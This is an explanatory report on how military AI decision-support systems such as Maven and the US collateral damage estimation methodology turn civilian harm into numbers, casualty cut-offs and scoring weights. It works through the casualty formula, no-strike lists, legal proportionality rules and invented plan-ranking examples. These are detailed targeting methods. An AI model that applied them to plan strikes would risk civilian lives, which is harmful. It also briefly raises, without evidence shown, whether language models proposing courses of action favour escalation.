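# Collateral-Damage Thresholds and Escalation Advice in Military AI: How They Are Encoded and Who Sets Them

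## What military decision-support tools do, and what the law of war asks of a strike

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers estimates, rankings or recommendations to a person who decides on the use of force. Armed forces use these systems to find targets, to predict how many civilians an attack would kill or injure, and to compare courses of action, the alternative plans a staff presents to its commander. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies to the US military. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a House subcommittee, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, reported that Maven had more than 50,000 users. He also stated that Maven and a companion data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in a few weeks of that year's campaign against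 Iran.

An officer may see something like this invented strike proposal. A map marks a missile launcher beside a row of shops, with 91 percent confidence that the object is a launcher. Three plans appear below the map, and the recommended one is the first, a single guided bomb from an aircraft eleven minutes away. The casualty estimate, which is the number of civilian casualties the planning method predicts for this attack, is four. Next to it is a button marked "approve". The main elements match public accounts of Maven. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* describes confidence scores, suggested weapons and ranked courses of action, which a human officer reviews before authorising a strike.

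Each of these numbers depends on people's choices and assumptions. Someone trained the model that produced the 91 percent and chose how confident it must be before a detection appears on the map. Someone also chose the weights, which set how much each goal counts against the others when a program scores options. With different weights, a slower plan might have come first. The casualty estimate of four is based on assumptions about how many people are in the shops at that hour. The button may be on this officer's screen only because four is below the casualty cut-off value, the estimate above which a strike needs higher approval.

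### The joint targeting cycle

Most of these choices come well before approval. US and NATO doctrine divide targeting into six phases, which staffs repeat and often run out of order. In the first, the commander sets objectives, such as stopping missile fire on a port. In the second, analysts identify, verify and rank possible targets, and the launcher goes on the list. In the third, the staff matches weapons to targets and estimates collateral damage, the military term for death, injury or destruction that an attack causes to civilians and civilian objects without aiming at them. In the fourth, the commander decides and assigns forces. The fifth is the mission itself, which must stay within the rules of engagement, the orders on when, against whom and with whose approval troops may use force. In the sixth, the staff assesses the result and uses that assessment in the next round.

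The use of AI tools varies across the stages of this cycle. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) judge that AI support for setting objectives is probably still more aspiration than practice. They place current and near-future uses in the later stages. Programs nominate targets, for instance by flagging a person whose pattern of life resembles that of existing suspects. One US start-up advertises a chatbot that helps planners choose a munition, and some commentators propose using AI to map critical infrastructure to improve collateral damage estimates. During the mission, software can track a target and indicate which weapon is available. Afterwards, it can help assess the damage.

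The case for such tools rests partly on problems with how staffs work without them. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the planning of US air strikes as a 72-hour process. Target development takes about 24 of those hours and the choice of weapons and aircraft about 30, with some overlap. Staffs have done most of the work on the target list in spreadsheets and slides, and the copies at different commands end up with different information. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that these version errors risk collateral damage and friendly fire. One current list is safer than several outdated ones, which is a solid argument for the software even without any machine judgement.

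They are more cautious about the choice of weapon, where they expect software to assemble information but not to replace the planner. To assign aircraft to hundreds of targets, they recommend the kind of algorithm that delivery companies use to plan routes. Someone has to specify the quantity that such an algorithm minimises.

### What the Maven Smart System does

RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), a commentary from a British defence think tank, lists the targeting tasks for which Maven hosts tools:

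- fusing data and intelligence;
- spotting, identifying, classifying and tracking objects and people;
- creating courses of action, then modelling, testing, revising and prioritising them;
- displaying intelligence or courses of action in visual form;
- cueing and tasking military assets, matching them to targets and synchronising fires;
- estimating collateral damage;
- assessing results after a strike.

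Many of these tools use AI, though not necessarily all, and the degree of automation differs from task to task.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user selects a target that a computer-vision model has detected and looks at the strike assets nearby. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the assets. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the strike from the same interface. In the Iran campaign, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven also generated courses of action that covered the direction of attack and the munitions. A former Maven technology chief told the journalist Katrina Manson that large language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots, can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action.

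Time, distance and fuel are all burdens on the attacker. RUSI lists the collateral damage estimate as a separate function, and neither RUSI nor CSIS explains whether the estimate affects a plan's ranking or only appears beside it. If it affects the ranking, the four expected casualties already count against the top plan; otherwise, the officer looking at the launcher has to notice them and weigh them unaided.

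The gain in speed is better documented. Stanley testified that targeting timelines had shrunk from days to seconds. According to both CSIS and a paper by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that took some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. However, the smaller group was working in exercises rather than a war, and the comparison measures staff labour, not how often either group chose the wrong target.

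### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system leaves each decision to its user. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a system that mistakes a civilian for a combatant. An autonomous weapon would attack unless something prevented it, whereas a decision-support system would lead to harm only if a person accepted its output and acted on it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, relied on this distinction in March 2026 when he wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

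The line is less firm than that assurance suggests, because it can depend on a setting. A designer could replace the "approve" button in the example with a "cancel" button and leave the rest of the software unchanged. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does. Blanchard and Bruun also point to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which can reduce the person in charge to a passive approver.

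### Proportionality and precautions

The law of war forbids attacks aimed at civilians. When the target is military, as the launcher is, two further duties protect the civilians nearby. Both are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

The first is proportionality. In the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' published text, article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack expected to cause incidental civilian deaths, injuries, damage to civilian property, or a combination of these, that "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) makes this a personal duty of "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must refrain from launching one that fails the test. If the failure becomes apparent only later, article 57(2)(b) requires them to cancel or suspend the attack.

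The wording contains no number. It requires comparing expected harm with expected advantage, which have no common unit. A casualty estimate of four covers only part of the expected harm, because it leaves out the damage to the shops. It also doesn't measure the advantage of the strike, which is greater if the launcher is about to fire on a city than if it has run out of missiles.

The second duty is to take precautions. Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one whose attack endangers civilians least.

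Suppose four casualties would not be excessive, but the attacker could destroy the launcher with no expected casualties by using a smaller bomb or waiting until the shops close. If either alternative is feasible, the attacker must take it, and the original plan is unlawful even though it is proportionate. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual presents the duty to take precautions and the ban on disproportionate attacks as rules based on the principle of proportionality. Just Security's *The Principle of Proportionality in the DoD Law of War Manual* argues for separating them because precautions are required even when an attack is proportionate. The essay's position is stronger, and the distinction matters for software. A threshold, meaning any number at which a rule changes what a commander may do or who must approve it, can stop a plan with a high casualty estimate, but it cannot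 reveal that a safer plan was left off the list.

Lawyers also disagree about which harms count. The Manual generally includes immediate or direct harm that an attacker can foresee and leaves out remote harm, but in one of its examples planners must count hospital patients who would die soon after an attack on a power plant. The Just Security essay would include all reasonably foreseeable harm, direct or indirect. Lawyers disagree, too, about wounded soldiers and military medical staff, whom the Manual generally leaves out of the proportionality test and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would include. A programmer who builds an estimating tool adopts an answer to both questions, knowingly or not.

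The usual standard for judging what is excessive is what a "reasonable military commander", with proper training and experience and acting in good faith, would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law likewise ties legality to an honest evaluation of what commanders knew when they planned the attack, and rules out hindsight. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol allows a fairly broad margin of judgement, but a commander's sincere belief is not enough if no reasonable commander would have shared it.

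Decision-support systems make it somewhat harder to say what information was available to a commander. CSIS, citing Manson's book, reports that US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. No commander can read them all, but a commander would struggle to plead ignorance of a clinic that one of them showed. The standard also does not settle how far a reasonable commander may rely on a ranking without having seen the weights used to produce it.

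### States outside the Protocol

Some of the states most active in recent wars never joined Protocol I. According to *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* on Kris Yotam's wiki, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but did not ratify it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Russia and China are parties. The ILA American Branch (2015), part of an association of international lawyers, traces the US refusal to a 1986 decision. The United States was particularly worried that the Protocol might give non-state armed groups the privileges of regular combatants. In 1987, President Reagan called the treaty "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed".

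The core rules still bind these states even though they have stayed out, because the rules are also customary law, which develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), a chapter of the ICRC's study of custom, finds that proportionality applies as customary law in both international and non-international conflicts. The humanitarian organisation Diakonia cites Rule 15 of the same study for the duty to take precautions.

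The details are less settled. *The Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities in Additional Protocol I* (2011), a review of official US documents, notes that no single authoritative list shows which of the Protocol's provisions the United States accepts as custom. One contested provision is the duty to choose, among similar targets, the one least dangerous to civilians. The Manual denies that this duty is customary law, while its legal critics maintain that it is. The United States, the largest user of programs that rank targets, does not accept that it is bound by this duty, although it is perhaps the easiest rule in article 57 to build into such a program.

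### Escalation and referral upward

Besides harming civilians, a recommended plan can cause escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. The American strategist Herman Kahn gave escalation its best-known image in *On Escalation* (1965), a ladder of 44 rungs that runs from a crisis largely for show up to all-out nuclear war. Kahn marked sharper breaks between some groups of rungs, including one at the first use of nuclear weapons. States can skip rungs or climb back down.

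Soldiers and officials also speak of "escalating" a decision when they refer it to a higher level of command, which is different from escalating a war. If the launcher belongs to a nuclear-armed state that has so far stayed out of the war, a strike on it could be a long step up Kahn's ladder even with a casualty estimate of zero. A casualty cut-off value would not send that strike to anyone more senior, so some other rule would have to. But in a war that has gone on for years, a strike may go all the way to a minister because of its casualty estimate and still not intensify the fighting.

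The people who build, command and study these systems disagree about much of what happens between detecting the launcher and pressing the button. Some want the software to contain explicit numerical limits on civilian harm, while others think a number would replace the judgement the law requires. They also disagree about whether AI tools have spared civilians or mainly made more strikes possible, and whether language models that propose courses of action favour escalation. Admiral Cooper's assurance depends on a person being able to recognise a bad recommendation and correct it in the time available, and some doubt that a person can. If a system is to contain limits, ministers, commanders and software suppliers each have some claim to set them.

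## How the US method turns expected civilian deaths into a number

In a US headquarters, the estimate of four casualties beside the missile launcher would come from the collateral damage estimation methodology. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's public instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01B, 2015) describes it in detail. Versions C and D have since replaced that text, and version E followed in July 2024, so some details may have changed.

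The method covers conventional weapons but not nuclear weapons or cyber operations. Crews who fire tank guns or machine guns straight at a target do not have to use it. The Joint Chiefs describe it as a mixture of probability, statistics and "operational art" that gives commanders a cautious picture of the risk to civilians. Analysts can do the whole calculation by hand, so it is fairly easy to see where each number comes from.

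### No-strike lists

Analysts first need to know which nearby buildings are civilian. Each regional command keeps a no-strike list of places and other entities that the law of war or US policy protects from attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sort the facilities into two categories. Category I contains the most sensitive, including hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps and dams. Category II includes homes, markets, shops like those beside the launcher, banks, fire stations and most power stations. Listing a building does not rule out an attack on a military target next door, but analysts have to account for the building when they estimate the damage.

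A building can lose its protection. If an enemy stores weapons in a school, the regional commander or an authorised deputy may take the school off the list and approve an attack on it. Troops who come under fire from a listed building may shoot back without waiting for that change.

Staffs must check every target against the latest list before an attack. They should also use imagery no more than 90 days old, though the commander can waive this limit and allow imagery up to 180 days old if intelligence shows no sign of change. The Joint Chiefs caution that passing on changes late raises the risk of unintended harm, and that automated estimating tools need accurate positions for the listed sites. Analysts must search the imagery for civilian buildings missing from the list, and may ignore only structures that are clearly uninhabitable, such as animal pens.

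### Five questions and five levels

The method rests on five questions, which staffs must answer before they attack any target:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method of attack spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian and noncombatant casualties is the attack likely to cause?
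5. Would the harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and do the rules of engagement require referral upward?

The casualty estimate answers the fourth question but only half of the fifth. Comparing it with the casualty cut-off value shows who must decide, but that person must still judge whether the harm would be excessive. Analysts do not answer the first question themselves, since they only confirm that someone else has identified the target. Yet the Joint Chiefs say in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from mistaken identification. The estimate of four would not include the driver of a water truck mistaken for the launcher.

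To answer the other questions, analysts work through up to five levels. At each of the first four, they draw a hazard area around the target and look for civilian objects inside it. If they find none, they rate the strike "low" and stop. Otherwise, they rate it "high" and go on to the next level.

Level 1 uses one hazard radius large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. At levels 2 and 3, analysts narrow the assumptions to a class of weapon and then to a particular one. At level 4, they consider the construction of nearby buildings and ways of containing the blast. These refinements are meant to shrink the hazard area, but they also restrict the attack more, which can endanger the mission or the attacking forces. At level 5, analysts estimate casualties.

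A "high" rating at levels 1 to 4 sends the analysts to the next level. Level 5 is the last, so it is the only level where "high" can be the final result. A strike goes to level 5 whatever its earlier ratings if the target also serves civilians, if the enemy has forced or tricked people into acting as human shields there, or if an attack could release toxic chemicals that no change of plan would contain.

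A strike rated "low" before level 5 normally never receives a casualty estimate. The officer considering the launcher strike sees an estimate of four only because analysts continued the assessment to level 5. If they had stopped at level 3, the officer would have no estimate, which is different from an estimate of zero.

Whether they stop depends on another set of thresholds. At levels 1 to 3, the limit is a 10 percent chance of a serious wound to an unprotected person standing in the open in a summer uniform. At level 4, it is 1 percent structural damage from blast to nearby buildings. A risk just under these limits counts as low, and nobody converts it into expected casualties. A long campaign could include many such strikes, and no total of casualty estimates would include their combined risk.

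### The casualty formula

At level 5, analysts fill in a worksheet with one row for each building or open area that the weapon's effects would reach. They leave out buildings that other structures or terrain would shield. The formula for each row is:

casualty estimate = (affected square feet / 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The affected area is the building's length times its width times its number of floors, multiplied by the share of the building inside the hazard area. Analysts estimate that share to the nearest 5 percent. The population density is the number of people per 1,000 square feet. Each building function has separate density figures for day, night and "episodic" events such as religious holidays.

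The casualty factor is the fraction of those people who are likely to become casualties, and it is either 1.0 or 0.25. Broadly, it is 1.0 for people outdoors and for people in a building that is at least partly within the inner half of the hazard radius. It is 0.25 for people in a building that only the outer half reaches. If the target serves both military and civilian purposes, the factor for people inside the affected part is always 1.0.

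Analysts then add up the rows, including any human shields they cannot protect by changing the plan and specialists' estimates for hazards such as toxic plumes or floods. They exclude voluntary shields, whom the US military treats as taking part in the fighting, but count people whose status is unknown. Finally, they round the total up to the next whole number.

Suppose a military target stands near a two-floor house that measures 40 by 30 feet, with a total floor area of 2,400 square feet. Half of that floor area lies inside the hazard area, so the affected area is 1,200 square feet, or 1.2 thousand. This example uses invented densities of 2 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 6 by night. The rules of engagement set a cut-off of 5.

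| Casualty factor | Time | Calculation | Estimate, rounded up | Against a cut-off of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Day | 1.2 × 2 × 1.0 = 2.4 | 3 | Within |
| 1.0 | Night | 1.2 × 6 × 1.0 = 7.2 | 8 | Above |
| 0.25 | Day | 1.2 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.6 | 1 | Within |
| 0.25 | Night | 1.2 × 6 × 0.25 = 1.8 | 2 | Within |

A strike is "5 Low" if the estimate is at or below the cut-off and "5 High" if it is above. If the estimates for only some periods are at or below the cut-off, the strike is still 5 Low but is restricted to those periods. With a factor of 1.0, the analysts would write "day attack only". With a factor of 0.25, the night estimate falls from 8 to 2, so the strike needs no restriction.

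Small differences in the inputs can have the same effect. If the night density had been 4 instead of 6, the night estimate would have been 4.8, which rounds up to 5, and the attack could have gone ahead at any hour. The casualty factor is even cruder. If the same share of each building is affected, one that just touches the inner half of the hazard radius has four times the estimate of an identical one just outside that half, although real injuries do not change so abruptly with distance.

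Rounding up adds some caution, mostly to small estimates. Rounding 0.6 up to 1 raises it by two-thirds, but rounding 7.2 up to 8 raises it by only about a tenth. Analysts round only the total. Three such houses by day, at a factor of 0.25, would come to 0.6 each and 1.8 in total, which rounds up to 2. Rounding each house separately would give 3.

### What a "high" rating does

If the cut-off in the example were 2 and the factor 1.0, both estimates would exceed the cut-off and the strike would be rated 5 High. The Defense Secretary or the President would then have to approve it, unless they had delegated that power. A high rating therefore sends the decision to a more senior official but does not forbid the strike. A low rating does not make the strike lawful, because three expected casualties could be excessive for a target of trivial value even if the cut-off were 5.

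The Joint Chiefs also state that other factors, such as the mission's objectives or the risk to friendly forces, may outweigh the estimate. They say that commanders should not treat the method as the sole reason to delay an attack on a lawful target, and that it does not limit their right of self-defence.

Under the same instruction, a target can also go to senior officials when its casualty estimate is low. Regional commanders must label a target "sensitive" if the expected political consequences or other serious adverse effects of striking it exceed limits usually set in the rules of engagement. Every 5 High target is sensitive, but a target with a low rating can be too, for example because weapon effects might cross a border. A launcher belonging to a nuclear-armed state outside the war could go to senior officials even with a casualty estimate of zero, if someone recognised the political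 risk.

The cut-off counts injuries as well as deaths, because the instruction's definition of a casualty includes the injured, although people often describe it as a number of deaths. An estimate of four could mean four dead, four wounded or some of each, and the commander cannot tell which from the number. The estimate also covers "noncombatants", which the instruction's glossary defines to include military medical staff, chaplains, prisoners and the wounded. In this respect, the method is broader than the proportionality test in the Defense Department's Law of War Manual.

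### Where the population densities come from

Analysts take the densities from a table for the country or region. The released 2015 copy lists the categories, such as single-family homes, schools, stores and places of worship, but the figures are blank. An earlier edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), required the regional commands to have the tables developed and keep them current, with help from the intelligence agencies. By 2015, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, was producing the tables, while the commands set the priorities and remained responsible for the tables in their regions. A command may use several tables for a country whose regions differ.

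The figures reflect what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "socialized cultural norms". They start from standard maximum densities for each activity, which should push estimates up. Commands can adjust the hours that count as day, evening and night to fit local habits. If they cannot assess those habits responsibly, they use nautical twilight as the boundary between day and night. A table that ignored a festival or a custom of sleeping at the workplace would be wrong for every building of the type affected.

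Analysts can replace the standard figure if they have better information, such as surveillance of when people come and go. In a Just Security article defending the method, several writers with military service stress that analysts must use a more refined figure where current intelligence allows one. That figure is good only for as long as the observation lasts, and observation depends on having a drone or a patrol to spare. The same writers warn that many procedures from counter-insurgency wars would be unworkable against an enemy of similar strength.

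Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst who later advised the Dutch civilian-protection group PAX, told Defense Daily that planners for the 2003 invasion of Iraq used historical census figures. He was sure that the data were very old and built a bias into the models. He later worked with a US university on ways to use mobile-phone data to estimate when people were in an area. The same formula might give very different estimates depending on which source it used.

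Analysts also have some discretion to base the analysis on the nearest building, the weakest one or each building separately. Assuming weaker construction can raise the estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require analysts to be consistent and to tell the commander what they assumed, but do not prescribe one approach for every case.

### What the estimate leaves out

The largest omission is probably people in transit, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars, because the estimate excludes anyone whose presence analysts cannot predict with reasonable certainty. If a bus stops outside the shops a minute before the bomb lands, its passengers are not counted among the four.

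The method also assumes that weapons work as designed, so it leaves out malfunctions and unknown delivery errors. It excludes secondary explosions, such as fuel or ammunition blowing up at the target, because analysts cannot consistently measure or predict them. When there is no time for a full analysis, forward controllers or aircrew may make a shorter "field" estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded form of the method that can increase the risk.

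The formula also omits most later and indirect harm. Specialists can add estimates for floods, toxic plumes and contamination, but the formula has no term for people who die because a strike cuts off their electricity or water. For example, if analysts cannot keep a weapon's effects away from a civilian transmission line and nothing else is at risk, they rate the strike 5 Low. The estimate includes damage to the line but not harm to patients in a hospital that depends on it. The Law of War Manual's power-plant example does include such patients, so a commander who relied on the number alone could miss harm that the law requires them to weigh.

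A US strike in Mosul, Iraq, on 17 March 2017 involved several of these problems. A bomb aimed at two snipers on the second floor of a building also set off explosives that the Islamic State group had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. According to investigation files that Defense Daily reported on in January 2021, bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. The staff skipped even an informal estimate because the snipers were an immediate threat to Iraqi troops within 65 metres, and because earlier observation had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general who approved the strike would have refused if he had known how many people were in the building.

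John Emery, a scholar who has written on the method, told Defense Daily that the failure to make a proper estimate was negligent. A proper estimate might not have prevented the deaths, because the analysts would have had to leave out the secondary explosion and, without better intelligence, would have used a standard population density for that type of building.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call it critical that level 5 estimates "never be portrayed as a precise 'casualty count'", and their instruction tells analysts and commanders not to treat the values as ground truth or an exact science. A screen that shows only a "4" beside an approve button omits that warning. For measures that reduce harm, the instruction requires that commanders be told about the assumptions, errors and uncertainties. Showing a range, or a note of what the analysts assumed, would come closer to that standard.

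### The dispute over calibration

The cautious choices, such as maximum densities and rounding up, should make estimates too high, while the omissions should make them too low. The formula alone doesn't show which effect is larger. The obvious way to find out is to compare estimates with actual civilian deaths across many strikes.

In Just Security's *Civilian Casualties* (2018), Larry Lewis, a researcher on civilian harm, and a co-author argued that the US military's estimation process "has never been calibrated with real world data". They proposed a study to find the kinds of situation in which the estimates were systematically wrong. They expected that errors could run in both directions. Correcting overestimates of casualties would give commanders more freedom to strike, and correcting underestimates could save lives.

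Lewis had helped write a 2010 study for the Joint Staff that, according to Defense Daily, already called for checking the method against real-world data. In 2021, he told the publication that nothing had come of the recommendation because no office championed such work and no one had budgeted for it.

Pentagon officials replied later that year, again in Defense Daily, that the process was rigorous and that they routinely updated it with analysis of weapons and strikes. A spokesman, Mike Howard, said that civilian casualties depend on many things, including the enemy's conduct, so it was "generally not practical" to isolate the effect of one estimating tool. Lewis strongly disagreed. He considered such statistics practical and necessary because he and his colleagues had observed differences between predicted and actual harm.

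The two sides were partly talking about different things. Howard's objection is a good one against trying to measure how many lives a particular piece of software has saved, since that would require knowing what commanders would have done without it. Lewis was asking for a comparison of predictions with results, which is simpler. Enemy conduct would affect those results too, but it would be useful to know about a consistent gap between the two in, say, strikes on occupied buildings, whatever the cause.

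A similar distinction applies to the defence in Just Security, which notes that the method draws on empirical data, historical observations and lessons from past operations. The 2015 instruction supports this, since its data come from weapons tests, combat observations and physics models. Such data can support the hazard radii without showing that the final casualty estimates are right, because an analyst may know precisely how far a blast reaches and still be badly wrong about how many people are in the house.

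Calibration also needs reliable counts of the dead and injured, which are hard to get after air strikes. Lewis and a co-author noted in a 2018 Just Security article that video may show several people killed but miss dozens more under the rubble. Garlasco told Defense Daily that the military had stopped ground investigations in 2015 and no longer talked to victims and witnesses as it once had. If these counts are too low, using them to calibrate the method would make future estimates too low as well. Just Security's *Legal Implications of the Defect in Pentagon’s Civilian Casualty Assessments* explains that this matters legally because commanders use what they learn from past strikes to judge the harm they expect from the next one.

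AI could help with estimates, and in 2018 Lewis and a co-author suggested using Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's Maven Smart System, for this work. But a machine-learning model would have the same problem if its training data omitted the people under the rubble, because its estimates would then omit them too.

It is not publicly clear whether anyone has calibrated the method since. In August 2022, the Pentagon released its *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, which covers data management and the assessment of civilian harm, both of which calibration would need. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *Civilian Harm* (2024) that the department had not resolved uncertainty about what would count as improvement under the plan. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in May 2026 that the department had made progress, having set up a steering committee, hired dedicated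 staff and issued new policies by February 2025 (DoD OIG, 2026). None of these steps is a comparison of predicted and actual civilian deaths, though they might make one easier.

The accuracy of the estimate matters for any limit that depends on it. If strikes on average harmed twice as many civilians as analysts predicted, a cut-off of 5 would in practice work like a cut-off of 10. Garlasco went further, concluding that there is little point in modelling civilian harm if commanders cannot trust the prediction.

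### What analysts still learn

The five levels in the 2015 text are still taught. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) sets out a five-day course with a lesson on each level. The Level 5 lesson is the longest, at three hours, and the course materials include the casualty estimation worksheet. Students must score at least 80 percent on both a practical and a written exam or retake the whole course. Schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands use the same material, as does a NATO centre in Britain.

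The syllabus does not include the worksheet, so the factors or the rounding may differ from those of 2015. The Pentagon did remove the casualty cut-off value from the method in 2018. But writers with military service say in Just Security that the rules of engagement still tie the authority to approve a strike to tolerance levels for civilian casualties. Analysts' estimates therefore still help determine who can approve a strike, even though the doctrine no longer uses the old name for the limit.

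Software has done part of this work for years. According to a 2019 US Air Force document quoted by Defense Daily, the joint forces had made a program called DCiDE mandatory for analysing collateral damage. The Pentagon later built DCiDE into a more automated imagery tool. US Central Command maintained that the method was neither an algorithm nor a computer program, and that such tools needed direct input from trained analysts.

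The Joint Targeting School's training reflects much the same view. Students may take the practical exam with an electronic worksheet or a calculator, and those who use a calculator get an extra 15 minutes. After the exams, students get a one-hour introduction to an automated estimating program, but the school does not test them on it.

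## How goals and limits are built into AI planning tools

A casualty estimate describes one plan, but a planning tool compares several. People's choices enter that comparison at five places:

- the goal that the tool scores, such as the chance of destroying the launcher;
- the weights between that goal and others, such as protecting aircrew or civilians;
- hard limits, which remove a plan whatever its score;
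- the list of actions that the tool may propose;
- the data and instructions that shape a language model's advice.

The designers of the display then decide how much of the result the officer sees. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on the US military, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such tools "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

### A scoring formula and its weights

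The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, not the formula of any real tool. A program scores three plans for destroying the launcher:

score = 100 × chance of success − 50 × own-loss risk − w × expected civilian casualties

Own-loss risk is the probability that the attacker loses an aircraft, and w is the weight on civilian harm. Plan A has a 0.90 chance of success, an own-loss risk of 0.10 and 12 expected casualties. The same figures are 0.75, 0.15 and 4 for plan B, and 0.50, 0.05 and 0 for plan C.

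| Weight w | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Top plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 67.5 | 47.5 | A |
| 2 | 61 | 59.5 | 47.5 | A |
| 3 | 49 | 55.5 | 47.5 | B |
| 6 | 13 | 43.5 | 47.5 | C |

Plan A starts with 85 points and loses 12 for every unit of w, while plan B starts with 67.5 and loses 4. They tie when w is 17.5 / 8, or about 2.2. Plan C always has 47.5 points, and B falls to that level when w is 5. So A scores highest when w is below about 2.2, B when it is between 2.2 and 5, and C when it is above 5. The facts about the launcher, the shops and the aircraft are the same in every row.

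One percentage point of success is worth one point, so a designer who sets the weight w at 3 would give up three percentage points of success to avoid one expected civilian casualty. Few people would state the trade-off to a minister so explicitly, but the program needs a number. Leaving civilian casualties out of the formula is the same as setting w at zero.

An error in the casualty estimate can matter as much as the weight, w. If analysts expected 6 casualties from plan A instead of 12, A would rank first at any w below 6.25 and B would never rank first. This is one reason the dispute over calibrating the US method matters for software that ranks plans.

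The formula also has no term for the value of the target, which proportionality depends on. A designer who wanted the score to reflect that value would have to add a number for military advantage and have someone supply it for each target.

Developers rarely publish the weights their planning tools use to score plans. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) presents a test bed called COA-Bench, where COA stands for course of action. Its default score for a plan is 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk. The formula has no separate term for civilian harm, although one of the five scenario types is a humanitarian evacuation. COA-Bench is a research program with synthetic scenarios, and its makers stress that it is not an operational tool.

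One of their experiments shows how much a scoring rule can matter. In each of 50 scenarios, the program drew eight possible responses for the opposing side. It chose the best one by the quality score alone, then by a weighted mix of quality and fit with army doctrine. The two choices differed in 56 percent of the scenarios.

### When a limit becomes an allowance

With a hard limit of 10 expected casualties, the program rejects plan A whatever the weight w is. The choice between B and C still depends on w.

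If the limit is 15 and w is zero, all three plans pass and A wins with 85 points. If planners found a version of A with a 0.91 chance of success and 15 expected casualties, it would score 86 and win instead. That change would add three expected casualties to raise the chance of success by one percentage point. The limit works as an allowance here because harm within it doesn't lower a plan's score. Combining the limit with a weight above zero avoids this, because each expected casualty then lowers the score even when the plan is well inside the limit.

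The US casualty cut-off value only determines when a plan is referred to senior officials. Coding it as a hard limit would make the software stricter than the policy and might keep those officials from seeing the plan.

### Programming the rules of targeting

The most detailed public attempt to turn the law into filters comes from the 2022 COINE workshop on norms and ethics in systems of interacting software agents. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers set out a framework for a hypothetical targeting system. They had a fully autonomous weapon in mind, but note that a decision aid might use only some of the parts.

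The system takes in intelligence and the circumstances of the case, and lists the possible attacks. It predicts the results of each attack and their probabilities, then scores each result on every "value" at stake, such as military advantage or civilian lives. To produce these scores, human annotators would label a set of possible results, and a machine-learning model would learn from the labels how to rate new ones. The system represents the commander's goal as a set of minimum levels that an attack must reach.

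Five filters then test whether an attack respects weapons treaties, meets the commander's goal, is proportionate, minimises harm, and satisfies the article 57 rule on choosing among similar targets. For proportionality, the system divides incidental harm by military advantage and classifies the attack as legal if the result is no greater than a threshold, p. Kwik and colleagues give no value for p. The system ranks the attacks that pass all five filters by military advantage alone.

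The three launcher plans show that the choice of p can decide whether a plan is legal. If military advantage is roughly measured as 100 times the chance of success, harm divided by advantage is about 0.13 for plan A, 0.05 for B and 0 for C. Plan A is then illegal if p is 0.1 but legal if p is 0.2.

The filter for minimising harm is harder to satisfy. Its formula selects the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, which is C. Suppose the commander's goal requires at least a 0.60 chance of success. C then fails the goal filter while A and B fail the harm filter, so no plan passes both. This follows from a literal reading of the framework, which runs the filters as separate modules and keeps only the options that pass them all. If a programmer applied the goal filter first and compared only the remaining plans, the tool would select B. That order seems closer to the duty to take feasible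 precautions. Kwik and colleagues write that commanders may choose a more reasonable option when a precaution would mean giving up too much military advantage.

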